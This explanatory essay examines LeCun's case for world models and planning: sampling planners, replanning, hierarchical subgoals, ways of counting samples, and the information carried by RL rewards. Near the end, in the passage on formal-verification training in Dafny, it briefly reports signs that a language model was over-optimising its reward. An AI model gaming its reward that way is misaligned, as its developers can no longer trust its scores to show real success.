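The four plans above end at distances of 1.5, 2.4, 0.9 and 3.5 from the goal. With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, their weights are 30%, 12%, 54% and 4%, and the averaged plan ends at about 1.6. At a temperature of 0.1, the best plan gets over 99% of the weight, while at a very high temperature all four count equally. The temperature therefore has to suit the scale of the costs, which depends on the latent space.

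MPPI averages plans, which can fail when a problem has several good solutions. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) says that MPPI handles such problems naturally, which seems too generous. If half the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it. A low temperature reduces this risk by giving one plan most of the weight, but then most of the other samples contribute nothing. CEM has the same problem when its elites come from both sides.

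MPPI is also slower than a trained policy. In the two-room task, PLDM took 13.4 seconds to compute a 200-step episode, while a policy trained by goal-conditioned Q-learning took 0.12 seconds.

No sampling method is best everywhere, and a better representation of the actions can matter more than a more sophisticated search. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compared the methods on four tasks, giving each the same number of model evaluations. With ordinary actions, both iCEM and MPPI did worse than CEM on most tasks. When the planners instead searched over learned "skills", which are compact codes for sequences of actions, drawing one batch of plans and taking the best was about as good as any other method on three of the four tasks.

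### What replanning repairs

Systems differ in how often they replan. PLDM replans after every action in the two-room task and after every four actions in its mazes. H-JEPA replans every ten steps in simulation.

Now add a wind to the one-dimensional example. The model still predicts $x' = x + a$, but the wind subtracts 0.5 at every step, so the real position is $x' = x + a - 0.5$. An agent that carries out its original plan of (1, 1, 1) without looking stops at 1.5, halfway to the goal. An agent that replans at every step does better:

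| Step | Position | Action | Predicted next position | Real next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The agent reaches 2.5 after five steps and stays there. At 2.5, the model predicts that an action of 0.5 will close the gap, but the wind cancels it exactly. Replanning more often would not help, and neither would a better search, because 0.5 is the best action according to the model. If the wind had been a single gust, replanning would have been enough, because the agent would have started its next plan from wherever the gust left it and reached 3.

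A constant wind requires a change to the model. Let the model be $x' = x + a + b$, with $b$ starting at 0, and correct $b$ after each step by a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction error:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha\,(x'_{\text{real}} - x'_{\text{predicted}})$$

After the first step, the model has predicted 1 but the agent is at 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, a single correction, which uses no reward, changes $b$ to −0.5 and makes the model correct. The agent keeps moving at full strength, reaches 3 after six steps, and holds its position there with an action of 0.5. In a noisy world, a smaller $\alpha$ would be better, though the model would learn more slowly.

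Someone could also get the agent to 3 by leaving the model alone and moving the goal to 3.5, but this works only while the wind blows. When the wind drops, the agent goes to 3.5, because the adjusted cost still compensates for an error that no longer exists. This is a good reason to fix the model, rather than the cost, when the model is wrong.

### Planning with subgoals

Planning is harder for long tasks because prediction errors accumulate, the number of possible plans grows exponentially, and the agent may have to move away from its goal before it can reach it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested which of these problems made V-JEPA 2's planner fail on a real robot arm. Given only an image of the final goal, the planner never picked up an object and placed it elsewhere. When the experimenters added an image of the gripper holding the object as an intermediate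 goal, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the same world model. The model's predictions were therefore good enough for the task, and the planner had failed because it lacked a subgoal.

A hierarchical planner finds subgoals by planning at a coarser scale first. Suppose an agent on a line can move −1, 0 or 1 at each step. There are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible 12-step plans. An upper level that plans in jumps of four steps has nine possible jumps, from −4 to 4, which gives 729 combinations of three jumps. The lower level then searches the 81 possible four-step sequences for one that makes the first jump, so the two levels consider 810 plans in total.

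HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, has two world models that share one latent space. The lower model $F^{(1)}$ predicts the effect of ordinary actions. The upper model $F^{(2)}$ predicts from one waypoint to the next, given a *macro-action* $l$, a short list of numbers into which another network has compressed all the actions in between. From the current latent state $z$, the upper level searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal:

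$$\min_{l_1,\dots,l_H} \lVert z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H}; z) \rVert_1$$

As in WARP-JEPA, the first latent state on the best path, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal for the lower level, which searches for ordinary actions that reach it:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_h} \lVert \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h}; z) \rVert_1$$

On the robot recordings, the lower model needs up to 16 successive predictions to look two seconds ahead, and the upper model needs one. The lower model was more accurate for predictions up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

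A macro-action needs enough numbers for the upper level to describe a workable route, but with too many, the upper level can propose subgoals that require movements too complicated for the lower level to find. Four numbers worked best for the robot arm. Macro-actions also have no natural limits, unlike the movements of a joint, so HWM stores examples from training and searches only within their usual range.

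H-JEPA gives each level a latent space of its own. The encoder $E^{(2)}$ at the second level takes latent states from the first level as its input, and training at that level rewards it for keeping whatever stays predictable over longer intervals. In a maze with a simulated four-legged ant, the upper levels kept the ant's position and lost much of the detail of its legs. To compare its own predictions with a subgoal from above, the lower level first passes them through the upper encoder:

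$$\min_{a} \left\lVert E^{(2)}\!\left(\hat z^{(1)}_{s}\right) - \hat z^{(2)}_{1} \right\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the number of lower-level steps in one upper-level step. The ant can therefore satisfy the subgoal by arriving at the right place with its legs in almost any pose. HWM's shared latent space would make the pose part of the target.

Separate latent spaces help when a scene has fast and slow parts. In the ant maze, a three-level H-JEPA succeeded almost twice as often as a matched three-level planner with one shared space. Using upper-level distances without subgoals improved only slightly on an ordinary planner, so the gain came from combining those distances with subgoals. In simulated tasks with a pushed block or a cube, where everything moves on similar timescales, the upper levels discarded little.

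An upper level can also choose bad subgoals. When Liu and colleagues decoded H-JEPA's top-level subgoals into maze positions, 14.3% of those in failed runs lay within 0.8 metres of a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful runs, and a few were inside one. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which adds an upper level to LeWorldModel, describes a related problem in which the search exploits errors in the upper model. In both HWM and H-JEPA, subgoals pass only downward, so a lower level that cannot reach a subgoal cannot change it. The upper level chooses again at the next replanning step, but if its model is wrong about the wall, it may choose the same subgoal.

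## What counts as a sample

LeCun's first premise is that model-free RL needs far more trials than a person or an animal does. The size of that gap depends on what counts as a trial. Researchers use "sample-efficient" in at least four senses, and which of two methods is more efficient can depend on the sense used.

### Four counts

Four things can count as a sample. The most literal is an *action taken in the real world*. This count matters most to LeCun's worry that trials are expensive and dangerous, because each action takes time, wears out equipment and might break something. *Recorded experience* is broader and includes video of other people and machines. *Task-specific experience* is narrower and includes only practice at the new task. LeCun's definition of intelligence, the ability to do new tasks with little or no training, relies on this count. The fourth is *computation*, often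 measured in hours on a graphics processor (GPU).

Suppose an engineer trains a policy from scratch to push the cup to its mark, and the policy succeeds after 30 hours of attempts on a real arm. Suppose a colleague uses *V-JEPA 2* instead, and it pushes the cup correctly on the first attempt. Its developers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video and the predictor on just under 62 hours of robot recordings, none of them from the labs where they later tested it.

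| Count | Policy trained from scratch | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at this task | 30 hours | None |
| Robot experience | 30 hours | 62 hours |
| All recorded experience | 30 hours | Over 1 million hours |

V-JEPA 2 would almost certainly have needed more computation as well. But the ranking also depends on how many tasks the robot has to learn. If learning each task from scratch takes 30 hours, three tasks require 90 hours of robot experience, while V-JEPA 2 still needs only its original 62.

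### Two hours of Atari

The best-known test of sample efficiency in RL is Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games. Each action lasts four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes at 60 frames per second. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) notes that a professional human tester had roughly this much practice before playing for a score. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) contrasts this budget with the 200 million frames used by DQN, an early deep version of Q-learning. That is about 925 hours of play, or 500 times the budget.

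The budget limits only what the agent does in the game. Its designers can train it on each recorded action as often as they like, and an agent with a world model can also train on any number of imagined steps. BBF, the model-free agent that Schwarzer and colleagues built, updates its network eight times for every action, while DQN updates once every four actions. Part of BBF's efficiency therefore comes from doing more computation on each piece of experience.

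Agents that reach similar scores with the same number of actions can differ greatly in computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares three model-based agents with similar overall scores. On the game Breakout, they took 17, 27 and 75 hours to train on the same type of GPU. Schwarzer and colleagues found that, with the same number of actions, the model-free agent BBF performed about as well as EfficientZero, which learns a model and searches with it, but took at most a quarter of the running time.

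The test also doesn't account for prior experience. The agents normally start with untrained networks, whereas the human tester had already spent years among walls, balls and falling objects. Giving both sides two hours of practice equalises only their experience with the task, so the comparison favours the person.

### The 20-hour driver

The same mismatch is much larger in LeCun's driving example. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun asks how people learn to drive "fairly safely" in 20 hours when imitation learning takes hundreds of thousands of hours and RL takes millions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) measures machine training in examples and trials instead of hours, citing millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated RL trials. Either way, the human figure covers only driving practice, while the machine's figure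 also includes whatever it must learn about objects and motion.

At 14 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 87,000 hours before a first driving lesson, and has spent many of them moving around, judging distances and watching traffic. A post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, describes people as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". The teenager also has an instructor who can explain a mistake in words.

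Counting those years narrows the gap but doesn't close it. One million hours, the low end of LeCun's figure for RL, is 50,000 times the 20 hours of practice and about 11 times the 87,000 waking hours. The smaller ratio is still rough, since an hour of childhood and an hour of simulated driving contain different things, but it is a fairer comparison of total experience.

LeCun can also defend counting only the hours of driving practice. If 17 years of general experience explain the teenager's speed, then a machine given a comparable amount of video, games and text should be able to learn to drive in 20 hours. A general learning method that could do this would be extremely valuable to makers of self-driving cars, and their reliance on huge amounts of driving data suggests that they don't have one. Current methods are therefore probably missing something, though the example doesn't show that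 it is planning.

### A four-year-old's data

The byte count for a four-year-old in LeCun's Brown lecture is an attempt to measure that earlier experience. It is the product of 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \times 1 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

The arithmetic is right, and LeCun rounds the result down to $1.1 \times 10^{14}$. The waking time of 11 hours a day is also plausible. For a language model, he multiplies $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens, or fragments of words, by three bytes each to get $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. The child's total is slightly larger, but that depends on the rate per fibre. At half a byte per second, the language model's total would be larger.

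Blind children learn about solid objects and falling cups with nothing from the optic nerves, so the $10^{14}$ bytes of vision in LeCun's estimate can't be a requirement for learning such things. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quotes LeCun as saying that blind children get the data through touch, but his calculation doesn't include a figure for touch.

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) object to counting bytes at all. They argue that video is highly redundant, while language is a compressed record of human experience, refined over generations. They add that language covers things no camera can record directly, such as justice or regret. They want world models to learn from every kind of data, including text. *PAN* (2025) describes a world model built along these lines, which uses a language model as its backbone to compensate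 for the sparse information in raw perception.

LeCun could reasonably reply that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A model can learn to predict a hidden part of a video only if the visible parts contain information about it. Television static fills a disk as quickly as any film, but it has almost no redundancy, so a model can learn nothing useful from predicting it.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of redundancy in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Their model received one video frame in full and had to predict another from a fraction of a second later. Giving it 10% of the second frame removed 90% of its error on the parts that stayed hidden. This supports both sides, because most of the second frame's bytes were nearly superfluous, as Xing and colleagues would expect, and the same redundancy allowed the model to learn to predict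 them.

The reply therefore supports using video as training data, but it doesn't justify the byte count. When V-JEPA 2's developers increased their training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by only 1.0 point. Selecting better clips from one large source of web video raised it by 1.4 points. Larger models gained more from the larger set, so volume still had some value. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues instead that the diversity of physical experience in the data limits how well a system can generalise.

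Infants also select their data. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) reviews evidence that infants prefer to look at faces and at sequences of intermediate complexity. An hour of what a child chooses to watch may therefore teach more than an hour of fixed-camera video with the same number of bytes.

### What the comparison with animals supports

People and animals might learn new tasks quickly because they plan, because they have already learned a great deal, or because they are born with useful structure. LeCun's argument for replacing policies depends on planning being part of the explanation, but the developmental evidence is stronger for prior learning and innate structure.

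To test learning from child-sized data, Aw and colleagues trained a model without labels on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, about three months of waking life. The model could track motion, judge depth, separate objects and predict what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, less than 1% of LeCun's 16,000 hours, did about as well on most tasks. This suggests that some basic perception can be learned without a huge or highly diverse dataset.

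The design of the model mattered. V-JEPA 2 did well on the physics test after its usual training but much worse after training on the children's video. Some of the differences on other tasks arose because the researchers' model came with a procedure for extracting answers and V-JEPA 2 did not. The physics test covered only short interactions and left out object permanence. Still, the successful model predicted pixels, which LeCun recommends against, and its efficiency came partly from built-in structure. Aw and colleagues call this "architectural nativism", meaning that the learning machinery is innate and the content comes from experience.

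Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, controlled experience more tightly. They used results from chicks that had hatched in darkness and spent their first week seeing a single virtual object from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, the chicks recognised it from new angles. The researchers simulated the chicks' view and used it to train vision transformers, a common type of image network. Most of the networks matched or beat the chicks. The networks trained on at most 80,000 images, equivalent to about 2.2 hours of simulated viewing, although they went over those images many times.

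This is good evidence against the idea that neural networks always need more visual data than animals. But the networks had the advantage of labels, which the chicks didn't have. To read out the networks' answers, the researchers trained a small classifier on labelled images of the objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, then tested it on the remaining range. The experiment also tested only perception, so it can't settle how many attempts an animal needs to learn an action.

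For some actions, that number is large. Dupoux and colleagues describe learning to walk as trial and error, since infants roll and crawl before they stand and don't begin by imitating how adults move. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* reports that toddlers take about 9,000 steps a day while they become skilled walkers. At that rate, they take 100,000 steps in about 11 days, which equals the number of actions allowed in Atari 100k. The comparison is inexact because each step involves many muscle commands. The practice is also unusually varied. *Variety Wins* points out that infants never repeat a step in exactly the same way or under the same conditions.

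Other animals need hardly any practice. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and directly disputes LeCun's view that unsupervised learning supplies most of intelligence.

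The genome can't specify every connection in a human brain, though. Zador estimates that it holds at most about 1 gigabyte, while a list of those connections would take about 460,000 gigabytes. It must therefore encode rules for wiring the brain, which leaves a lot to be learned, especially by humans, who have long childhoods. The genome is also tiny compared with LeCun's $10^{14}$ bytes of vision, but evolution selected its contents over hundreds of millions of years, so comparing the two by size repeats the mistake of treating bytes as knowledge.

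Counting evolution as part of an animal's learning creates a problem for LeCun's use of animals as evidence against RL. Zador suggests viewing evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm in which the signal is the number of offspring. Dupoux and colleagues, LeCun among them, accept that no animal starts from a random network, and they point out that a whole life is one data point for an evolutionary process. On this view, an extremely slow process of trial and reward produced the fast learner that LeCun admires. Engineers can avoid repeating that process by designing useful structure themselves or getting it through pretraining, but then the structure deserves some of the credit for how fast the system learns.

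None of this rules out planning as a further cause. Dupoux and colleagues describe animals as switching between habits and planning, depending on the task and how well they have learned it. But pretraining can also make a policy learn faster. Dupoux and colleagues cite CURL, an RL system that first learns a compact description of the Atari screen and then trains a policy on it. CURL performed as well as an agent that received a hand-coded description of the game. To show that planning itself saves practice, researchers would need to compare a planner and a policy that have the same pretrained encoder and the same amount of experience with a new task.

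### Reading a claim of sample efficiency

When comparing sample counts, it helps to ask what was counted, for which task, and after what prior training. The task should include a standard of performance, because learning to pass a driving test takes less practice than learning to handle rare emergencies. Described this way, an Atari 100k result is a score after two hours of play in each game, starting from an untrained network, with no limit on computation. The claim for V-JEPA 2 is that it can do simple manipulation with no practice in the test labs, after training on 62 hours of robot recordings and a million hours of video. The teenager in LeCun's example learns to drive fairly safely in 20 hours of practice, after 17 years of life and with a brain already shaped by evolution.

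## How much can be learned from a reward

LeCun argues that RL needs many trials because a reward carries little information and because the agent cannot compute gradients through the real world. Both reasons hold for an agent that starts with an untrained network. But RL on pretrained language models uses equally sparse rewards and can produce large gains quickly, so the number of trials also depends heavily on what the agent knows at the start.

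### The cake in bits

Since 2016, LeCun has compared intelligence to a cake to argue that rewards carry too little information. In the version that Synced (2019) quotes, unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. In 2019 he replaced "unsupervised learning" with "self-supervised learning", which means learning to predict one part of the data from another, as a JEPA does.

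LeCun compares learning methods by how much information the machine gets from each sample. He estimates a few bits for RL, 10 to 10,000 bits for supervised learning, and millions of bits for self-supervised learning. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In an early interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun put the label of an image at a little under 10 bits, which is right for a choice among 1,000 categories, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$. In RL the machine only finds out now and then whether it did well or badly, and he concluded that it could not learn anything complicated this way without a great many trials. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the number of trials "insane".

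The figure for self-supervised learning is the least informative of the three because, like the child's byte count, it includes redundant data, which makes up much of a video. A JEPA also ignores details it cannot predict, so by LeCun's own reasoning many of those millions of bits are not worth learning.

### What a pass or fail can convey

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the cup reaches the mark and 0 otherwise, and succeeds with probability $p$. The average information in one result is at most the entropy

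$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is exactly one bit. At $p = 0.01$ a success is a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08. If only one sequence of movements works, a teacher who demonstrated it would convey $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the harder the robot finds the task, the further a reward falls behind a demonstration:

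| Success rate | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives a similar limit for policy-gradient methods, the type of RL that developers mostly use on language models. After each episode, a simple policy-gradient method changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

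$$g = A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The sum is the direction that would make the actions just taken more likely. The *advantage* $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. The method moves the weights in that direction if the reward was above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it was below.

The update's direction depends only on what the agent did, so the reward affects the update only through the single number $A$. The update therefore cannot convey more information about the reward function than the entropy of $A$. With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed baseline, that is at most one bit per episode, regardless of the episode's length or the network's size. A policy that never succeeds learns nothing, because its reward never varies.

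Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, works out what this means for the amount of computing needed in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a language model can gain at most about 3 bits from each token of text for most of its pretraining. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on a long task, to gain at most one bit. Ord concludes that switching to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. He also points out that much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has little value.

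Another limitation of the entropy bound is that it applies only to what the agent doesn't yet know about the reward function, not to the skill it can gain from a reward function it already has. The rules of Go fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. A program that has the rules needs only computation, not more information, to work out their consequences. Playing millions of games against itself is one way of doing that computation. The same applies to a program that practises mathematical proofs with a proof checker.

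### Why noise adds trials

Even when a reward carries a full bit, an agent needs many attempts to find out which of its actions led to it. Suppose the robot makes 100 small movements, each equally likely to be to the left or right. Only the first affects the result, and the cup reaches the mark if that movement is to the right. Each movement has its own weight, which sets the odds of moving right, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.5.

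After one attempt, the update contains 100 numbers, each either +0.25 or −0.25. The number for the first movement is always +0.25, because going right always coincides with success. The other 99 are positive or negative at random, because those movements did not affect the result. A single attempt is not enough to distinguish the useful number from the rest. Averaging over 100 attempts shrinks the random numbers to a typical size of 0.025, a tenth of the useful one, but the combined size of all 99 is still about 0.25. An accurate differentiable model would give a slope of zero for all 99 irrelevant movements in one backward pass, which is the advantage LeCun has in mind.

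Rare success makes this worse. Many of the language-model experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This happens in 92% of groups when the success rate is 1%, and in fewer than 1% of groups when it is 50%.

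### Getting more from each attempt

RL can learn from more than the reward. Suppose the cup is equally likely to end up in any of 100 squares, one of which is the goal. A pass-or-fail reward carries 0.08 bits, while a record of where the cup stopped carries 6.6. *Hindsight relabelling* uses that record. If the cup misses the goal and stops in square 37, the agent treats the attempt as a successful demonstration of how to reach square 37 and trains a goal-conditioned policy on it.

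An RL agent can also learn to predict what it will see next. *LoRA Without Regret* acknowledges that its one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because a model-based agent also learns from its observations. Dreamer is one such agent. CURL, the agent that first learned a compact description of the Atari screen, also gets information from its images beyond what the reward provides.

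Designers can also make the feedback more informative. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares a score from 1 to 10, which can carry at most 3.3 bits, with written feedback from another language model. A comment of 1,024 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 150,000, could in theory carry about 17,600 bits. A real comment carries far less, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense. Ord similarly says that a more finely graded reward, such as a partial score, can carry more bits, but that it isn't clear a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

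These methods weaken the claim that RL must learn from a few bits per trial. They also support LeCun's view that the missing information is in observations, because relabelling and prediction both get it there. But none of them requires an agent to search when it acts.

### Bits about the task

The number of bits also doesn't measure their relevance. A July 2026 blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, accepts Ord's arithmetic but argues that it compares the wrong things. Little of the large amount of information a model gets from predicting the next token is relevant to solving a particular kind of problem, while the very small amount it gets from a reward is all about success. The post notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and that next-token prediction never does.

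In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze a language model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes. RL raised the model's accuracy on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same number of parameters to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83%. They suggest that imitation wastes capacity because a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording as well.

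The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned, because the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same kind of problem in a second set of tests by Morris and colleagues, which used a different setup. Their results across six sets of mathematics problems are better evidence. The average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL could change only 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when it could change the whole model. Changing 13 parameters (26 bytes) was therefore enough for about two-thirds of the improvement that came from training the whole model.

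*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an even simpler example of how much a few bits can matter. Choosing the best of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about the correct answers, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. If the runs differ widely in quality, that choice can change the test score by many points.

### A better starting point

A small correction can only have such a large effect if the model is already close to a good solution. Suppose the robot has to get ten movements right in a row. If it gets each one right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and the reward provides an average of about 0.01 bits of information per attempt. If earlier training has raised its accuracy to 95% per movement, it succeeds in 60% of attempts, and the same reward provides about 0.97 bits per attempt, almost 90 times as much.

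In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's developers had already trained it on mathematics, and it could already do nearly every step of the problem. The reference answer was slightly wrong. On a test of 500 competition problems, training on this problem or another like it raised accuracy from 36% to about 74%, roughly as much as training on 1,209 problems did.

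Although the model trained on only one example, it attempted that problem 1,024 times in every training step. It reached 69.8% after 60 steps, or about 61,000 attempts, and 74.0% after 1,860 steps, or 1.9 million. Wang and colleagues say their method saves no computation and may need more. The ten-step gains in the blog post call for the same caution, since ten steps at this scale would be over 10,000 attempts.

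Much of the gain also had little to do with mathematics. The untrained model often drifted into repetition and never stated a final answer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it for any answer in the required format, right or wrong, it reached 65%. When they removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output more, it reached 63.4% after 20 steps. Rewarding correct answers added several more points, so RL taught the model something beyond the format. But a model from another family, Llama, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% with one example and to 43.2% with the full set.

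*One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to other subjects. RL on one elementary algebra problem raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across mathematics, the sciences and other fields from 6.4% to 29.2%. Training on a standard set of thousands of mathematics problems raised it only to 19.5%. After RL on the single problem, the model's biology score rose from 5.1% to 51.7%. Since the problem contains no biology, the model must have learned the biology earlier, and RL made it use that knowledge or state its answers properly.

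The biology result looks like a counterexample to Ord's prediction that RL will improve the particular skills that developers train but add little breadth. But the result is compatible with his prediction if the breadth came from pretraining.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how RL changes a model's output. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model with an RL-trained version of it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. RL had raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues then let the original model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, made at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to start with the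 word "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of it.

A few tokens can redirect a whole answer, because the model bases everything it writes afterwards on them. The experiment shows that the original model could carry out most of each solution by itself once it had chosen the right approach. RL may still have learned more than a few rules, since somebody had to run the RL model to know which tokens to substitute.

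These experiments fit LeCun's cake analogy well, since most of the model's knowledge comes from self-supervised pretraining and RL adds a small but valuable correction. The experiments also show that the size of the reward signal only partly explains RL's long training runs. Classic game-playing agents had to learn both perception and strategy from rewards, while a language model starts with most of the abilities it needs. According to the blog post, this is also why developers now put so much work into "mid-training", which trains the model on examples resembling the tasks ahead so that it succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

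### What developers disclose

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, but *LoRA Without Regret* reconstructs the training of a large one, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, the rewards carried no more than about 0.7 megabytes of information.

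Ord notes that the leading companies don't usually publish the length of their training episodes, so he had to estimate it from DeepSeek's models and from outside tests. In a separate analysis based on OpenAI's benchmark results, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he finds that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation when answering. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, says in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that the data on RL scaling is thin. These figures are too sparse to show how much of the ability of the 2026 reasoning and mathematics systems comes from RL, pretraining or longer reasoning at the time of use.

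### Silver and Sutton's opposing case

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, give reward a much larger role than LeCun does. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge, learning and perception, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It argues that a simple goal in a rich environment can require complex behaviour. An agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would have to learn to recognise, reach and carry them, and might have to learn to negotiate if others were collecting them too.

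This hypothesis is about what reward can produce in principle, so it doesn't contradict LeCun's premise about the number of trials. *Reward is enough* explicitly offers no "theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning agents". TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that even RL's successes in simplified environments had needed the computing budgets of very wealthy companies, and that the physical world is far more complex.

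In the 2022 paper, LeCun replies that reward plays only a minor role when an agent learns by predicting the world. This argument is also about efficiency, and both views could be correct. Reward could determine what an agent's abilities are for, while the agent develops them mostly by learning to predict. An agent that maximised reward would have good reason to learn a world model if that helped it get more reward.

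In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They expect this experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in Turing Post). They argue that imitation cannot take a system much beyond what people already know. Their leading example, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, is AlphaProof, an RL system from Google DeepMind that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by practising with a formal proof checker.

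Sutton has since been as dismissive of language models as LeCun. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, a report on a talk in Singapore, he predicts that people will come to see them as a "momentary fixation of the world". The two men also agree that agents need world models. Silver and Sutton want agents to develop one, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, and Sutton's Dyna combined a learned model with RL more than 30 years ago. Sutton and LeCun disagree mainly about the role of reward. Silver and Sutton think an agent should keep improving its behaviour through the rewards that follow from acting, while LeCun thinks that should be a last resort.

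AlphaProof supports Silver and Sutton's argument better than it supports a general theory of agents. A proof checker reliably checks every attempt, and failed proofs do no damage.

### Cheap trials and slow ones

A reward of one bit is often enough when a computer can run and check each attempt. Developers can make millions of attempts in parallel, and they can choose problems that the model solves about half the time, so that each attempt is as informative as possible. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run in which a language model learned to write code in Dafny, a programming language whose software checks proofs of correctness. The run used about 200,000 calls to the checker, and the average reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.581. The reward gave partial credit, so 0.581 is not the share of problems solved, and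 later in the run there were signs that the model was over-optimising the reward.

How much a learner can learn from a reward is unsettled even in theory. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open problem when pass-or-fail rewards are statistically sufficient and when a learner needs richer supervision.

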